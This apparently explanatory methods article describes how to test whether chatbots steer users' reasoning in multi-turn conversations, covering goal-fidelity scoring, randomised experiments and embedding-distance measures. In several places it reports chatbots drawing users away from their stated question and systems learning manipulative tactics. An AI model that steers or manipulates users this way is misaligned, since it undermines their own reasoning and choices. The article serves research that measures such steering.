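# How to test whether chatbots steer users' reasoning in multi-turn conversations

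## What steering means and what a test must show

Conversational steering occurs when a chatbot's behaviour moves a user's questions, reasoning or choices in a particular direction. It can build up over several turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), and the user may not notice it. Researchers study it with randomised experiments, records of ordinary use and interviews. Much steering is helpful, but some is harmful. It is often hard to tell from a transcript alone whether any steering took place.

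In an invented conversation, a woman tells a researcher that she wants to decide whether to buy a flat or keep renting, and then asks a chatbot. The chatbot sets out both options fairly and ends its first reply by asking how large a deposit she has saved. When she answers, it estimates what she could borrow and asks whether she would want a fixed or a variable mortgage rate. It ends later replies with questions about the length of the loan, early repayment and brokers. By the sixth turn she is comparing two lenders' fees, and renting has not come up since the first reply. Every fact the chatbot gave her was correct, and it never advised her to buy.

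Her *stated question* is what she told the researcher beforehand. *Drift* is the growing distance between that question and the conversation, whoever causes it. A *redirection* is a change of direction that one speaker proposes and the other goes along with. This conversation has several small ones, all proposed by the chatbot. Calling any of this *steering* makes a claim about cause. The closing questions steered her only if they led her somewhere she would not otherwise have gone, and she may have meant to ask about lenders all along.

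Drift can occur without steering. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had people ask chatbots health questions of their own. One user asked an ordinary chatbot what the Prevnar vaccine protects against and then asked whether type 2 diabetes can be reversed. That chatbot's first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations, so the user probably changed the subject unprompted. Steering can also occur without drift. All six turns could stay on buying versus renting while every reply gave the advantages of buying before those of renting and at greater length.

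A user may also change the question for good reasons. If the woman learns in the second turn that her deposit is far too small for any flat in her city, she has an answer, and asking how to save faster is progress. *Goal fidelity* allows for this, because it is the degree to which a conversation serves the stated question or a revision of it that the user chose. But it can be hard to decide whether the user chose a revision. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 people thought aloud as they looked up health information with a chatbot. Eight relied on the chatbot's follow-up prompts, which sometimes helped and sometimes led them into topics they had not planned to discuss. Someone who goes along with a prompt has in a sense chosen the new topic, so a study needs a rule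 for when that counts as revising the question.

### Intention, harm and manipulation

A chatbot can steer users without anyone intending it to. The cause can be a general line in the system prompt, the instructions that whoever runs the chatbot gives it and that users normally never see. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, even the unpersonalised version was instructed to "propose a new line of conversation" if the user seemed to be running out of things to say. Such a line could steer someone choosing between renting and buying a flat towards buying, because buying offers more to ask about, even if whoever wrote the line never thought about mortgages. Training can have a similar result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system trained to win approval, clicks or watch time may learn to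 manipulate people even though its designers never wanted that. They therefore treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate matters, any of which may be present without the others.

Steering need not be harmful. In the first of Sayres and colleagues' studies, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked clarifying questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. The questions shaped what participants talked about, and one participant liked that the chatbot behaved more like a doctor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, includes a coding category for replies that direct users back to their own values, such as "What matters most to you here?" Users can react differently to the same habit. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a participant who was venting welcomed an abrupt change of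 subject from a chatbot named Day, because ChatGPT's agreement tended to make the spiralling worse. Another participant complained that Day's constant questions left her no room to organise the conversation.

Persuasion is influence directed at what a person believes or does. A question about deposits can steer a conversation without arguing for anything. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of persuasion by how they work:

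- **Rational persuasion** has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.
- **Manipulation** deliberately gets round or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.

A chatbot is using rational persuasion if it shows the woman that buying would cost her less than renting over ten years and sets out the sums for her to check. It is manipulating her if it warns that she must act this week when no deadline exists. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, a "process harm", even if it fails. They count bad results separately, as "outcome harm".

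They took the distinction from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which adds that sound arguments can also lead to harm. For example, a person may accept good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues also concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a fitness coach might cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls the distinction contentious.

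It is also unclear what a chatbot does "deliberately". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) considers an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones raise sales or engagement. If a person had chosen the same versions on purpose, many people would call the result manipulative. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, or say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Some philosophers instead ask whether the system or its designer lacks care about how the influence works. A test for steering can leave this dispute open, because it measures an effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

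Manipulation is also different from unnoticed influence. An influential philosophical account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples, because their targets can hardly miss them. And a user can fail to notice a suggestion that is harmless and useful.

### The causal question

A test must show whether the user would have reasoned differently with another chatbot, or with none. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) applies the same standard to decisions, saying that AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. This definition covers both a doctor who finds a cancer only because of AI image reading and a doctor whom the AI talks out of a correct diagnosis, so showing that AI caused a change doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

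Comparing a chatbot with another chatbot tests something different from comparing it with no chatbot. If the comparison is with no chatbot, the conversation about the flat may have changed the woman's mind simply by telling her how much she could borrow. If it is with the same chatbot without its closing questions, any difference comes from those questions. Comparing her views before and after the chat tests neither. As Carroll and colleagues observe, people change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when the news brings their beliefs up to date.

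Suppose she rates her leaning towards buying after the chat, from 0 (certain to rent) to 100 (certain to buy), and call the rating Y. The effect of the closing questions on her is

Y (with the questions) − Y (without them)

and nobody can observe both terms, because she comes to the question fresh only once. Experiments get round this by estimating an average over many people.

*Random assignment* determines by chance which version of the chatbot each participant uses. Without it, people who already leaned towards buying might choose the mortgage conversations, and their existing preference would look like an effect of the chatbot. Each randomly assigned group is an *arm* of the experiment. The *control* is the comparison arm, which shows what would have happened without the steering under test. The difference between the two arms' mean ratings estimates the average effect of the steering.

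The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how much people's answers vary. If the SD is 20 points and the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 20 points of the mean. Researchers can also express effects in SDs, which lets them compare studies that used different scales. If ratings average 58 with the questions and 50 without, the effect is 8 points, or 8/20 = 0.4 SD.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range that a study calculates around its estimate, by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 people in each arm, the interval for the invented result is

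8 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 8 ± 5.5

or roughly 2.5 to 13.5 points. With 25 people in each arm it would run from about −3 to 19, and the study could not exclude an effect of zero.

Two chatbots' intervals can overlap even when a test finds a difference between them, so the interval that matters is the one around the difference. In their largest study, Sayres and colleagues had 130 people use two chatbots each, in random order. Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the chatbot built to ask clarifying questions (interval 3.99 to 5.03) and 3.69 turns with the ordinary one (3.22 to 4.15). These intervals overlap slightly, but a test of the difference gave p = 0.025, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 1 in 40 studies if the chatbots did not differ. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the questions.

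### Four things to measure

A study of steering can measure four quantities, each from different evidence.

| Quantity | In the flat-or-rent conversation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's attempt | Replies end with questions about mortgages | The chatbot's messages |
| The user's uptake | She answers those questions or builds on them | Her next messages |
| The change in reasoning or choice | She leans further towards buying than she would have done | Ratings, reasons or decisions, compared between arms |
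| Whether the user noticed | She can say that the questions led her away from renting | Her answers when someone asks her afterwards |

*Uptake* is the degree to which a message answers, acknowledges or builds on the one before it. Researchers sometimes call an attempt followed by uptake "steering". In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) define an attempt as a follow-up question or a request for information at the end of a reply, and sort turns by whether the user followed the attempt, ignored it or met none. The method works on hundreds of thousands of turns. Users ignored more attempts than they followed, so counting attempts does not measure uptake. But if the chatbot asks which city the woman lives in and she names it, the turn counts as successful steering, even though the exchange may not have changed her reasoning. The definition also misses attempts that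 involve no question, such as always starting with the case for buying.

An attempt to steer a user can fail because the user overlooks or misunderstands it. In one of Sayres and colleagues' studies, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the chatbot's clarifying questions. Some had overlooked the questions in the long replies, and one thought they were rhetorical. A stronger attempt also doesn't guarantee a larger change. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model told to use manipulative tactics used them more frequently but often changed no more minds.

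Uptake is an equally poor guide to what people think. *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, describes a participant who disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few of its suggestions out of curiosity about how they worked, intending to delete them. The user of the flat chatbot might similarly answer every mortgage question out of politeness and renew her lease the next day. An assistant's influence can also extend beyond the text people accept. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), people wrote a social media post with an assistant that favoured one side. The posts leaned towards the assistant's view even among people who took ample time to write, so the convenience of accepting its text could not account for the effect. Opinions also differed in a later attitude survey.

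A test needs to measure separately whether users notice steering, because feeling in control is weak evidence that they weren't steered. Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in charge of their text, but the study suggests that this feeling may have hidden the assistant's real influence, which was on the selection of ideas. Carroll and colleagues also warn that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may itself incline them to say yes. Neither a report of influence nor a denial therefore shows whether a change occurred.

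*Unnoticed steering* is steering that the user does not report or identify when asked in a suitable way, so a study must show both that users changed and that they failed to report it. But an experiment measures the average change across a group, which doesn't show which users were steered. Suppose 100 users lean 8 points further towards buying, on average, than the control group, and 90 of them deny any influence. Some of the 90 may be right, because the chatbot may have moved half the group by 16 points and the other half not at all.

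## Fixing the user's question and scoring whether it gets answered

To judge whether a conversation served the user's question, a researcher needs a record of that question made before the chatbot's first reply. The transcript is a poor substitute because the user's first message may not reveal the question. For example, someone deciding whether to buy or rent a home might start by asking how large a deposit banks want, and anyone reading the transcript would think she had only wanted to know about mortgages.

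### Recording the question before, during and after the chat

The simplest way to record the user's question is to have them write it in a sentence or two, in their own words, before opening the chat. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 adults wrote about their past year and were then randomly assigned either to write three personal goals or to retype three that a language model had drafted from what they wrote. The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure, but people felt less committed to them (4.53 on a 7-point scale, against 6.05 for goals people wrote themselves). Of the 332 who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those with their own goals had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those with the model's. If a researcher or chatbot rewords a participant's question, the participant may likewise feel less committed to it, and a chatbot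 may lead them away from it more easily.

People's own questions are often vague, and settling one ambiguity can raise another. "Is buying worth it?" could be about money or security, and the number of years to consider may matter only if it is about money. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, call this chain ambiguity. They tested 12 language models on turning ordinary requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request was for coaches who had "disappointing seasons". The model had to find out that this meant a losing record, and then whether to use the team's record for the whole season or only for the coach's time in charge. Every model raised both points in fewer than 5% of such conversations. A chatbot that picks one reading without asking narrows the question without visibly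 changing the subject. Researchers can reduce the vagueness beforehand by asking users which options they are considering and what would count as an answer, but users may then have done much of their thinking before the chat begins.

Asking users to restate their question during the chat helps show when it changed. For example, after the third turn, the researcher asks the user to write one sentence on what they are trying to find out now. If the woman writes "which mortgage to get", she has probably stopped considering renting by then. But people abbreviate, and she may leave out something she still cares about. The interruption may also prompt her to return to her original question.

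*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a chat interface that tracks a user's goals without interrupting them. A language model infers goals from each user message. The software combines similar goals, replaces an old goal with a newer one that resembles or contradicts it, or keeps both. It then marks whether the chatbot's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. Replacing goals is a problem for research on steering, because after several messages about mortgages the software could swap the woman's original goal for one about mortgages and mark every later reply as confirming it. Locking the original goal prevents this. Coscia and colleagues locked the goals in their own test, in which 20 people wrote an article to six fixed requirements. After each reply, participants rated how well it met one randomly chosen requirement and how consistently earlier replies had met it. These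 ratings record the user's own judgement at each turn, but they also keep reminding the user of the goals.

After the chat, the researcher can ask users to recall their original question before showing them what they wrote. Chi and colleagues told participants that they didn't need to remember everything exactly and should write "what comes to mind". They scored the topic and the details separately. This would suit a chat study too, since the woman may remember that she asked about housing but forget that renting was one of the options. People also forget things without using a chatbot, so only a difference in recall between arms is evidence that the chatbot contributed. Accurate recall doesn't show that the question still guided the conversation, because she may remember asking about renting but not have thought about it after the first reply.

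### Whether writing the question down changes the result

People sometimes behave differently because someone is measuring them, which psychologists call *reactivity*. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* lists changes in motivation, expectations and goals as possible reactions. The woman might bring the conversation back to renting in the third turn only because she had just written "buy or keep renting?" The study would then understate how far the same chatbot moves people who never write their question down.

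The closest evidence comes from research on whether asking people about a behaviour changes it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that such questions increased the behaviour by 0.24 SD on average, with larger effects among students and for easy or socially desirable behaviours. Other reviews found smaller effects. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, wrote that their own review had reached a different conclusion and that the case for using the effect in public health was limited. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* cites a pooled effect of 0.09 SD, with signs that it was inflated because null results went unpublished. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review,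 found that questionnaires had an effect of 0.06 SD, with 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else.

These effects are small, but they concern behaviours such as flossing and giving blood. The effect might be larger in a chat study, because the conversation starts minutes after the writing and is on the same subject. The experiment by Chi and colleagues can't show whether it is, because everyone in it had written goals of one kind or the other.

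If both arms write their question down, the writing cannot by itself create a difference between them, though it can change the size of the difference. A researcher can check for this by having a random half of each arm write the question and the other half write about something unrelated. Suppose the chatbot's closing questions move people 8 points towards buying if they wrote nothing relevant, and 5 points if they wrote their question. Writing has then removed 3 points of the effect. With 50 people in each of the four groups and an SD of 20, the 95% confidence interval around that figure is

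3 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(4/50) = 3 ± 11

so the check needs a far larger sample than the main comparison does. A cheaper precaution is to collect the question some days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

### Telling a chosen revision from a lost question

Liu and colleagues also devised a test for whether a request has changed. They treat a database request as a set of commitments, such as which records to include, which columns to show and how to sort them. If S₁ is the set before a message and S₂ the set after it, the request has drifted when

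S₁ ⊄ S₂

meaning that at least one earlier commitment is missing from the later set. Additions alone don't count. In the example about coaches, the user first wanted the years 2000 to 2010 and then asked for all years. The later set lacks the limit on years, so this is drift. Asking for the same list sorted by number of wins would not have been.

After the user withdrew or replaced something, every model dropped at least one commitment from its query in at least 94.9% of cases, but only about 45 to 55% of the new queries were correct. The first measure is lenient because it counts dropping any commitment, even the wrong one. Removing a condition was the hardest case for 10 of the 12 models, although it leaves the simplest query to write. Liu and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working out which commitment the user has withdrawn. People who code chat transcripts face a similar problem,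 because it is easier to see that a conversation has changed than to identify which part of the question was dropped.

To apply the test to the flat example, suppose the woman wrote beforehand, "Should I buy a flat or keep renting, given that I may move for work in three years?"

- **Before the chat:** buying, renting, a possible move in three years.
- **By the sixth turn:** buying, type of interest rate, length of loan, lenders' fees.

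The test detects drift because renting and the move are missing from the second set. The mortgage details are additions, and the test would have detected no drift if she had discussed all of them while still weighing them against her rent and her possible move.

The test works less well in chats than on databases. A database query includes every commitment that still applies, so a missing one has been dropped. In a chat, if she stops mentioning renting, she may have given it up or may intend to come back to it, and asking her to restate her question gives better evidence of which than the transcript does. The test also counts it as drift if she learns that her deposit is too small and asks how to save faster, even though that is a sensible revision. In the benchmark, the user announces every change, so there is no need to work out whether the user chose it.

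Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, made the user's decision the thing that varies. In one of their tasks, a user is working out the cost of four bags and suggests changing to two. In one version the user then accepts the change, and the right answer falls from $300 to $150. In another the user rejects it, and the answer stays at $300. Two further versions contain no proposal. In one of these the user asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags, and in the other the conversation simply continues. Across 414 tasks and eight models, average accuracy was:

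| What happens partway through | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% |
| The user asks clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Rejected changes hurt performance the most, even though they left the task unchanged. When a model failed after a rejection on a task it had solved without interruption, its answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time. A chatbot may therefore continue with something the user has turned down, so a topic appearing in its later replies is not evidence that the user agreed to it.

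In these tasks the user makes the proposal and then clearly decides. The chatbot in the flat example instead asks the user whether she wants a fixed or a variable rate. That question takes buying for granted without openly proposing to leave renting aside, so she has no proposal to reject. A workable rule is to count a revision of the question as chosen only if the user introduces it or accepts it after the chatbot openly proposes it, for example by asking "Shall we leave renting aside?" Under this rule, answering the question about rates counts as uptake but not as agreement.

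This rule will miss decisions that users keep to themselves. She may have ruled out renting after the first reply and seen no need to say so. Researchers can show users their written question afterwards and ask whether they meant to drop each missing part, but some people will give a reason they didn't have at the time. It is safer to report the results with and without the revisions that users claimed only afterwards. Even when users openly agree to a revision, the chatbot may have steered them into it.

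### Building a goal fidelity score

A score for goal fidelity can follow from the same list of parts.

1. Two people who have not seen the transcript divide the written question into parts and agree on a list.
2. Raters read the transcript and mark each part as answered, replaced with the user's agreement, or dropped.
3. For each replaced part, the raters check whether the chatbot answered whatever took its place.

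If n is the number of parts, a the number answered, and r the number whose agreed replacement the chatbot answered, then

goal fidelity = (a + r) / n

If the user withdraws a part outright and puts nothing in its place, it leaves the list and n falls by one. Here is the score for the conversation about mortgages and for another in which the woman learns that her deposit is too small, asks how to save faster, and gets an answer:

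| Part of the stated question | Six turns leading to mortgages | Deposit too small, then saving |
|---|---|---|
| What buying would cost her | Answered | Answered |
| What renting would cost her | Dropped | Replaced, and answered |
| How a move in three years matters | Dropped | Replaced, and answered |
| Which option suits her better | Dropped | Replaced, and answered |
| **Goal fidelity** | 1/4 = 0.25 | (1 + 3)/4 = 1 |

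The parts can have different weights. If she says before the chat that the last part matters three times as much as each of the others, the first conversation scores 1/6, or about 0.17. Raters also need a rule for partial answers. The chatbot's first reply described renting in general terms, which one rater might accept while another might want a figure for her own rent.

Researchers can check how far raters agree with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

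κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters give the same mark to 85% of parts and would match on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raters should not know which arm a transcript comes from. Evidence from medical trials suggests this matters most for subjective judgements like these. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated benefits by 0.23 SD in subjective ratings on a continuous scale, but it found almost no bias when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also found signs of exaggeration, though it rated most of the evidence as low in certainty.

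Hiding the study arm from raters is difficult when the steering is visible in the text, because a rater who sees a mortgage question at the end of every reply can guess which arm the transcript came from. One solution is to use two groups of raters, neither of which needs to know what the study is testing. One group reads transcripts without the closing questions and marks which parts of the user's question the chatbot answered. The other reads the full text and judges whether the user agreed to change the question.

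The evidence of steering is the difference in average score between arms, because a score can also be low for other reasons, such as the user changing the subject or stopping early. Longer conversations have more chances to cover every part of the question, which is a reason to compare arms with equal numbers of turns.

### Comparison with the final-intent completion rate

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations with a simpler measure. Before each conversation, a language model writes one sentence describing the goal the user must reach by the end. Another model plays the user for up to ten turns. A judge, also a language model, then reads the transcript and decides whether the chatbot meaningfully helped the user reach that goal. The final-intent completion rate is the share of conversations judged complete.

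The test covered 17 chatbots and two sets of simulated users. With users described by short demographic profiles, nearly all the chatbots had rates of 0.95 or higher, which leaves little room to tell them apart. With users described in long passages drawn from real conversations, rates ranged from 0.525 to 0.900.

A chatbot could score well on completion but badly on understanding the user along the way. At each turn, Gong and colleagues had the chatbot describe what the user wanted, then compared that description with the simulated user's actual intent by measuring the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). On the second set of users, Seed-2.0-Lite had the largest average distance, 0.672, and one of the highest completion rates, 0.886. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the smallest average distance, 0.149, and a completion rate of 0.781. These distances measure how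 well the chatbot understood the user, not how far the conversation moved.

For research on steering, the completion rate can be too high or too low. If the woman's goal is "decide whether to buy or keep renting" and she leaves having decided to buy, a judge could mark the conversation complete even though nobody worked out the cost of renting. If she chooses to ask about saving instead, the judge could mark it incomplete, because the goal is fixed at the start. The goal fidelity score separates these cases, but it requires more work and judgement from raters.

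The completion rate is much cheaper to measure. When Gong and colleagues used a different judge on a small sample, the related 1-to-5 rating of satisfaction with the outcome barely changed. But they had not yet compared the completion verdicts with human judgments, and the same underlying model played the users and judged the results.

### A voice assistant's departures from its sessions

Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, had 80 people aged 65 or over talk to a voice assistant over three days. Each session had a set purpose, such as checking on mood, planning physical activity or reminiscing. The researchers scored both missing parts and departures from the plan. They wrote the plans themselves, so the scores don't measure departures from a question the participant brought.

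A language model applying the researchers' coding scheme labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 replies (10.5%) as drift, across 449 sessions. Drift included content outside the session's goal, actions the session did not allow, and procedural errors such as ending too early. Disallowed actions were the most common type, appearing in 54% of the 214 runs of drift. Mood check-ins, for example, were for assessment only, so offering coping advice would count. Of the 449 sessions, 289 had no drift. The rate was 24.4% of replies in physical activity sessions and 2.0% in reminiscence sessions.

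In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and peaked later. In the sessions on physical activity, it rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% in the seventh. Three other types peaked in the eighth tenth, at 20% to 30% of replies. Viranda and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically, but the pattern suggests that a study scoring only the first few turns could miss most of the drift.

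The drift labels are unreliable. In a check of 12 sessions, the model flagged only 15 of the 30 replies that human coders marked as drift, with no false alarms. In another 36 sessions, agreement between human and model drift rates was 0.22, where 1 means identical scores. Agreement on the share of required components that the assistant delivered was better, at 0.59 to 0.82 across the two checks. This gives some support to scoring a conversation by its components, since it seems easier to agree on whether a listed component is present than on whether a reply has drifted.

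The two measures also detected different faults. In the sessions on social life, 5.2% of replies drifted, but the assistant delivered only 59% of the components that the session's therapeutic methods required. In the check-ins on memory, 11.5% of replies drifted, but the assistant delivered 92% of the required components.

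## Measuring how far a conversation moves from the question

Scoring goal fidelity takes at least two people and a close reading of every transcript. It takes less work to have software measure how far each message is from the stated question. The software compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually several hundred long. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings.

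To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers usually treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow. If embeddings had only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.8. Two arrows pointing the same way have a cosine of 1. If q is the embedding of the stated question and xₜ the embedding of what someone says at turn t, then

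drift at turn t = 1 − cos(q, xₜ)

Drift is 0.2 for the two short lists above. Drift can in theory range from 0 to 2, but most embedding models produce values in only part of that range.

The text at turn t can be the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. Separate curves for the two speakers are more useful, because chatbots usually write much more than users and would dominate a joint curve. A researcher can also embed something other than the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested whether language models stay in character by asking them the same questions before and during a conversation and measuring the distance between the answers. The equivalent for users is to compare the stated question with the user's restatement of it during the chat. (The word "drift" has other meanings too. In *Drift No More?* (2025) it is the divergence between two models' word predictions.)

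### Summarising the curve

Suppose a user's first five messages lie 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.55 from her stated question. Researchers can summarise these invented distances in several ways:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.70 / 5 | 0.34 |
| Final distance | The last value | 0.55 |
| Slope | Best-fitting straight line | 0.116 per turn |
| Area under the curve | Average of each neighbouring pair, added up | 1.375 |

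To get the slope, multiply each distance by its turn's position relative to the middle turn, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared positions:

(−2 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.22 + 0 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.55) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 1.16 / 10 = 0.116

If all five messages had been at a distance of 0.34, the mean would be the same and the slope would be zero. The final distance depends on a single message, often something like "thanks, that helps". The area grows with the number of turns, so comparing conversations of different lengths requires dividing it by the number of intervals. Here that gives 0.34 again.

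Psychiatrists used similar measures before chatbots were common, and one of their studies shows why the choice between mean and slope matters. Morgan, Diederen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*, asked people to talk about pictures and compared each sentence with a standard description of the picture. Mean closeness to the description separated 16 patients with a first episode of psychosis from 13 healthy people better than any of the other 11 measures. The patients' speech was less related to the picture throughout, but the slope, which measures how closeness changed as they went on, did not differ significantly between the groups. A chatbot that narrows the question in its first reply could produce the same pattern, with a high mean distance from the question and a flat slope.

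Gong and colleagues also measured direction with the rank correlation between turn number and how close the chatbot's description of the user's intent came to the final goal. This measure does not assume that closeness changes at a constant rate. A positive value means that the descriptions tended to get closer to the goal.

### Distance and satisfaction

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) reports the largest test of distances from a goal described in users' own words. The researchers collected about 2,100 conversations between paid participants and an AI assistant. Each participant described their goal and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The one goal quoted in full begins "I wanted the model to", which suggests that at least some participants described their goal after the chat, when the conversation could already have changed their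 view of the goal.

From each conversation Gooding and Grefenstette calculated a set of features that they call TRACE. Many are distances between embeddings:

- the average, smallest and largest distance of the assistant's replies from the goal
- the distance of the final reply from the goal
- the slope of the replies' distances from the goal
- the distance of each reply from the message it answers
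- the distance of each user message from the user's previous one

The TRACE features were then tested on whether they could pick out the more satisfying of two conversations. A model using only TRACE was right for 68.20% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the full transcripts was right for 70.04%, which was not a statistically significant difference from TRACE alone. Combining the two gave 80.17%, so the features contain information that the language model missed. Not all of that information is about distance, because TRACE also includes the number of turns, the time people took to write and the gaps between messages.

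The regression results are more relevant to steering, but their labels are confusing. The feature called "Model Adherence to Goal" has a coefficient of +2.54, which sounds as if people were happier when the assistant kept to their goal. The formula given for it, however, is the average *distance* of the replies from the goal. An average distance 0.1 greater therefore went with a rating about 0.25 points higher. Other features point the same way:

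| Feature | Coefficient | What went with higher satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of replies from goal | +2.54 | Replies further from the goal |
| Smallest distance of a reply from goal | +1.80 | Even the closest reply being further away |
| Distance of final reply from goal | +1.62 | Ending further from the goal |
| Slope of replies' distance from goal | +10.48 | Moving away from the goal |
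| Average distance of replies from the user's latest message | −1.33 | Replies closer to that message |

Gooding and Grefenstette sometimes seem to interpret a measure by its label instead of its formula. They write that satisfaction in accessibility support was associated with goal-oriented interactions, but every statistically significant coefficient for distance from the goal in that category is positive, which means satisfaction was higher when the distance was greater.

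These correlations don't show that moving away from the goal pleases people. Long, detailed replies may be far from a one-sentence goal and also be popular. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant took longer to generate its replies, which fits this explanation. Satisfaction was also much lower when the assistant repeated itself, and a chatbot that keeps repeating the user's request stays close to it. Some other features, including the distance between the whole conversation's average embedding and the goal, had a curved relationship with satisfaction and no significant linear trend.

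Satisfaction ratings cannot be used to measure goal fidelity. In these data, people preferred replies that stayed close to their latest message, even if the conversation was moving away from their goal. The woman with the flat might give top marks to a chatbot that answered each of her mortgage questions well but never returned to renting. Using a language model to rate satisfaction is no better. Gooding and Grefenstette's model predicted the ratings slightly less well when they gave it the user's goal.

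Staying close to one subject doesn't always make a conversation between people go well. In *The More Similar, the Better?*, Yu, Chuang and colleagues (2023) recorded about 50 married couples discussing a disagreement and a topic they both enjoyed. In the enjoyable conversations, partners felt better when successive turns were less similar in meaning, but the disagreements showed no such link.

### Distance and changes of opinion

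A user's opinion can also change while the conversation stays on the question. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured both opinion change and movement away from the question in *The AI's Poker Face*. They randomly assigned 616 people in the UK either to talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes or, as a control, to record their own views. The model was instructed to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough in one arm and that it has gone too far in another. In a third arm, it had no assigned position. It was not instructed to persuade anyone in any of the arms.

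Before and after the conversation, participants rated feminism from 0 (not gone far enough) to 10 (gone too far). Compared with the control, ratings fell by 0.96 points with the "not far enough" model, rose by 0.38 with the "too far" model, and fell by 0.37 with the model that had no assigned position.

In an exploratory embedding analysis, Frantzi and colleagues measured how far each speaker's messages were from two baselines. One combined both speakers' first three messages, and the other combined everything the user said. Neither was a question the user had written down. In every arm, users moved further than the model. The "not far enough" conversations stayed fairly steady and gradually came back towards their opening. The "too far" conversations kept moving away from their opening, and the model moved towards the user late in these conversations. The estimates are uncertain for messages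 40 to 60, which most conversations probably never reached.

The arm with the largest change of opinion therefore had some of the steadiest conversations, and opinions changed less in the arm where conversations drifted most. Three arms on one topic can't establish a general rule, but they show that a conversation can stay near its starting point while the user's view moves. The users' greater movement also doesn't mean that they were leading, because someone who answers one leading question after another may move far from the starting point while the chatbot repeats its case. An opening used as the baseline may already contain steering if it includes the chatbot's first replies.

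Embeddings are poorly suited to detecting a change of conclusion because they mainly represent topic. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three embedding models instructions to find arguments for or against a given claim. With the best model, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but in another test it increased the share of arguments that were on the requested side but about a different claim, from 5.6% to 12.9%.

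*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one version raised it to 0.98. "I should buy" and "I should not buy" may likewise score as nearly identical, so a study needs to measure the user's conclusion separately.

### Useful detail, message length and the embedding model

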